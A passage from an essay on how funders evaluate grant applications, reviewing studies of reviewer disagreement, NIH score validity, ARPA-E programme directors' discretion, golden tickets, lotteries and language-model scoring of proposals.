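Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.75 as good, and the Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it. SFF's minimum for 2026 came to three opinions per applicant. On these figures, a different set of three recommenders would have moved a third of the top-half applicants into the bottom half.

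Better reviewers may not reduce this disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that subject experts disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, though they had expected the experts to agree more. More thorough reviews reduced disagreement by only about 6%. Most of the disagreement came from the particular application, and very little came from reviewers who were consistently outliers. Finer scoring scales don't help much either. A scale with more than five categories loses very little information, according to a calculation in the study that gives the NIH figure. The detail in an S-Process curve is therefore useful for deciding how much to give, but it can't make an uncertain opinion of the project more accurate.

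Although agreement is low in some cases, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who judge European Union research fellowships. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

Evaluators may also find it easier to recognise weak applications than to identify the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the poorer applications 81–82% of the time, but 33–35% for the top ones. Some of this gap is expected by chance, because two reviewers who each picked one application in five at random would still agree with about 80% of each other's rejections and 20% of each other's choices. Even so, the pattern suggests that a quick first filter, such as SFF's entrance test, should remove clearly weak applications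 and leave the harder choices to people with more time.

Evaluators who know the applicants have information that science reviewers lack, so they might agree with each other more. But the formula assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes, and their mistakes won't be independent if they all heard the same story about an applicant from the same friend.

### Whether good scores predict good research

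Two economists compared the scores NIH reviewers gave with the later results of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores about 10 percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. An outside economist told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

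The economists compared grants from the same panel and year and controlled for the applicant's earlier papers, grants and institution. About three-quarters of the link between reviewers' scores and citations remained, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs. This is encouraging for funders who assess people they don't know, and a reason to read the proposal even when they know the applicant well.

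The study covers only funded projects. The economists left out rejected ones because a grant itself helps a scientist publish, so comparing the two groups would have mixed up the effect of the money with the quality of the idea. As a result, nobody can tell from the study how many excellent projects NIH turned away.

Researchers also dispute where the scores are informative. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data. As *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) summarises the result, the scores pick out the top 2% but give essentially no information about differences between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. When two grants from the top 20% differ in productivity, the scores rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NIH usually draws its funding line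 between the 10th and 20th percentiles, so the scores are least informative where panels have to choose. Even the success with the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists get good scores and many citations.

In about 1% of cases in the data, NIH had funded an application despite a very poor score. These projects earned more citations than their scores predicted, which hints that individual discretion can help. But staff may have overruled the panel only when they had unusually good reasons, and they might not do as well if they overruled it often.

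For long-term risk grants, the nearest equivalents to citations are papers, later funding and jobs in the field. The NIH result suggests that evaluators are modestly able to pick work their field will later value, but it can't show that the field values the right things. This is a more serious problem in AI safety than in cancer research, where researchers can eventually check whether patients get better.

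### Programme directors and champions at ARPA-E

ARPA-E is a US agency that funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. They collect outside reviews of every full proposal and recommend which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the agency does not strictly follow the reviewers' rankings.

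In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) analysed 1,216 proposals submitted to a funding agency from 2009 to 2015. An average of three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and the agency's directors chose 31% of the proposals. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the same number of proposals in order of average score. Goldstein and Kearney call these projects "promoted".

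The directors gave weight to a proposal's average score, and an extra point raised its chance of funding by 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average, they tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers. The estimate implies that a proposal with scores of 5, 2 and 2 was about 24 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three 3s.

This estimate loses statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney exclude proposals with fewer than three reviews, while the preference for a high top score gets stronger. A low bottom score made no clear difference once they accounted for the top score. The directors seem to have wanted a champion for each project and accepted disagreement to get one.

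They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when average scores were the same. Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, and only about 2% of reviews used "creative", so the result may mean little.

The LTFF's threshold vote, with its near-veto, worked almost the opposite way. In the S-Process, the champion spends the money directly. An ARPA-E reviewer has no money to spend, so a controversial project also needs the director's approval, which gives some protection against a champion who is wrong.

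The next question is whether the promoted projects did worse. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors:

| Result | All finished projects | Promoted projects compared with the rest | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one publication | 45% | 6 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 3 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
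| Outside funding, a new company, a product or similar | 32% | 3 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that promoted projects performed equally well on average, but the ranges are wide enough that they could have missed a large difference in either direction. In another of their comparisons, projects that the directors funded despite an especially low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The reviewers who gave those scores may have seen real weaknesses, although one such result among 15 comparisons could easily be chance.

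The study tests whether low-scoring projects did worse, but not whether projects that divided reviewers did. It has no results for high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. It also covers at most six years, while an energy breakthrough could take decades. The paper discloses that Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

This is still the most relevant evidence for a funder deciding whether to back proposals that have a champion or those with the highest average scores. Relying on champions did not visibly damage early results at an agency where experts make the final choice after reading independent reviews. A long-term risk funder could copy that arrangement more easily than it could find experts who are independent of its applicants. ARPA-E hands a proposal to another director when the first has a conflict of interest, and a small AI safety funder might have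 to do this for many of its applicants. The study also provides little evidence about championing projects that might do harm, because a failed battery project mostly wastes money.

### Risky proposals, golden tickets and lotteries

*Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022) tested whether reviewers dislike risk by showing them short statements about proposals, some altered to add a risk. For every kind of risk, most reviewers thought the riskier version deserved a worse score. The reviewers did not see or discuss whole applications, and few of those invited took part. Goldstein and Kearney also cite earlier research that found a bias against more novel proposals.

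In studies of science funding, "risk" mostly means that the research may not work. A donor who believes in hits-based giving should mind this less than most reviewers do. In long-term risk work, the word can also mean that a project might cause harm, which is a reasonable basis for a lower score. A committee that asks for a single score can't tell which kind of risk lowered it, so it would do better to ask about each separately.

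One proposed remedy is the golden ticket, which lets a reviewer fund one proposal without anyone else's support. IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, calls the idea promising and wants agencies to pilot it. A recommender's budget in the S-Process already works much like a set of golden tickets. A voting committee could add golden tickets without changing anything else. For example, if ten reviewers can award 20 grants and each has one ticket, they can award up to ten grants with tickets and the rest by average score.

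If scores near the funding line contain little information, as the NIH findings suggest, the committee loses little by giving up the projects it ranks 11th to 20th. A ticket is also more informative than a top score, because a reviewer can give a 5 to any number of projects but has only one ticket. This limit offers some protection against harmful projects too, since a reviewer who mildly favours one will probably use the ticket on something else. It doesn't stop a reviewer from using the ticket on a friend's project, so a long-term risk funder would still need a conflict-of-interest rule and a check for possible harm.

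Another remedy is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw selects from the rest. Pier and her co-authors recommended this after their 2018 study, and some funding calls already do it. Supporters hope to save reviewers' time and limit favouritism. For funders of long-term risk work, a lottery would keep evaluators from using friendship to break ties, but also from using their knowledge of the applicants, which may be the best information they have. It makes most sense for borderline applicants whom evaluators have already checked for harm and can't rank.

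A lottery would also let funders fairly compare applicants who got money with similar ones who didn't, a comparison they now lack. Suppose a funder draws 20 winners from 40 borderline applicants and checks after three years who still works in the field. If half of such people normally stay, chance alone could make the two groups differ by about 30 percentage points. Combining the results of five such rounds would reduce this to about 14 points. The funder would learn whether its grants keep people in the field, but not whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

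### Language models as reviewers

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six language models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, which fund social science and engineering. The councils required the team to use models that could run on a secure computer without internet access, so the test covers small models from 2025 and none of the strongest ones. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions. The table compares its average scores with those of human evaluators (1 would mean an identical ranking):

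| | Correlation with an individual reviewer | Correlation with an individual panellist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model was only slightly worse than a human reviewer at matching another reviewer. It was much worse at matching the panellists, who had all read the reviewers' scores and comments, which gave them a shared reason to agree. The model was also at a disadvantage because it saw only two sections of each application. Its scores clustered tightly around 4.7 out of 6, so a funder could use them to rank applications but not as grades.

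A funder with three human reviewers might add such a model, after rescaling its scores to have the same spread as theirs. Given these correlations, the model would improve the prediction of another reviewer's score about half as much as a fourth human would. That could be worthwhile for a funder short of reviewers, but less so if the human reviewers had already read the same model's summaries.

An earlier test raises some doubt about what the models respond to. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it read only titles and summaries, but 0.24 when it read the full text. The sample is too small for the difference to mean much, but a careful reader should do better with the full text. The model may have based its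 scores on topics and methods that experts tend to like. In a small field with strong fashions, such a model would give fashionable work higher scores.

Matching the experts is also a questionable goal. Earlier researchers had found that women in the same Swedish competition needed to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, and a model that matched the experts' scores perfectly would have reproduced this disparity.

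Some funders give models a narrower job. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses a model to flag the weakest proposals, which two people then check quickly. It rejects a flagged proposal without full review only if both people also judge it weak. Sandström and Thelwall describe the resulting reduction in reviews as small. *SAGE* (2026) describes a tool for foundations that assesses a long application on separate criteria and links each judgement to evidence in the text, so that a reviewer can check and correct it. The paper argues that this matters more than whether the model can write like an expert. SFF's recommenders could have used something similar in 2026 in place of plain AI summaries.

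A model that reads only the application can't account for an earlier project the applicant abandoned, which is a good reason to leave decisions to people. It also can't account for a close friendship between the applicant and a recommender, so funders could use it to check for bias, a use that Thelwall and colleagues also mention. If a committee consistently ranks its acquaintances far higher than a model does, the members may know something important or may be favouring friends, and the funder can ask them to explain.
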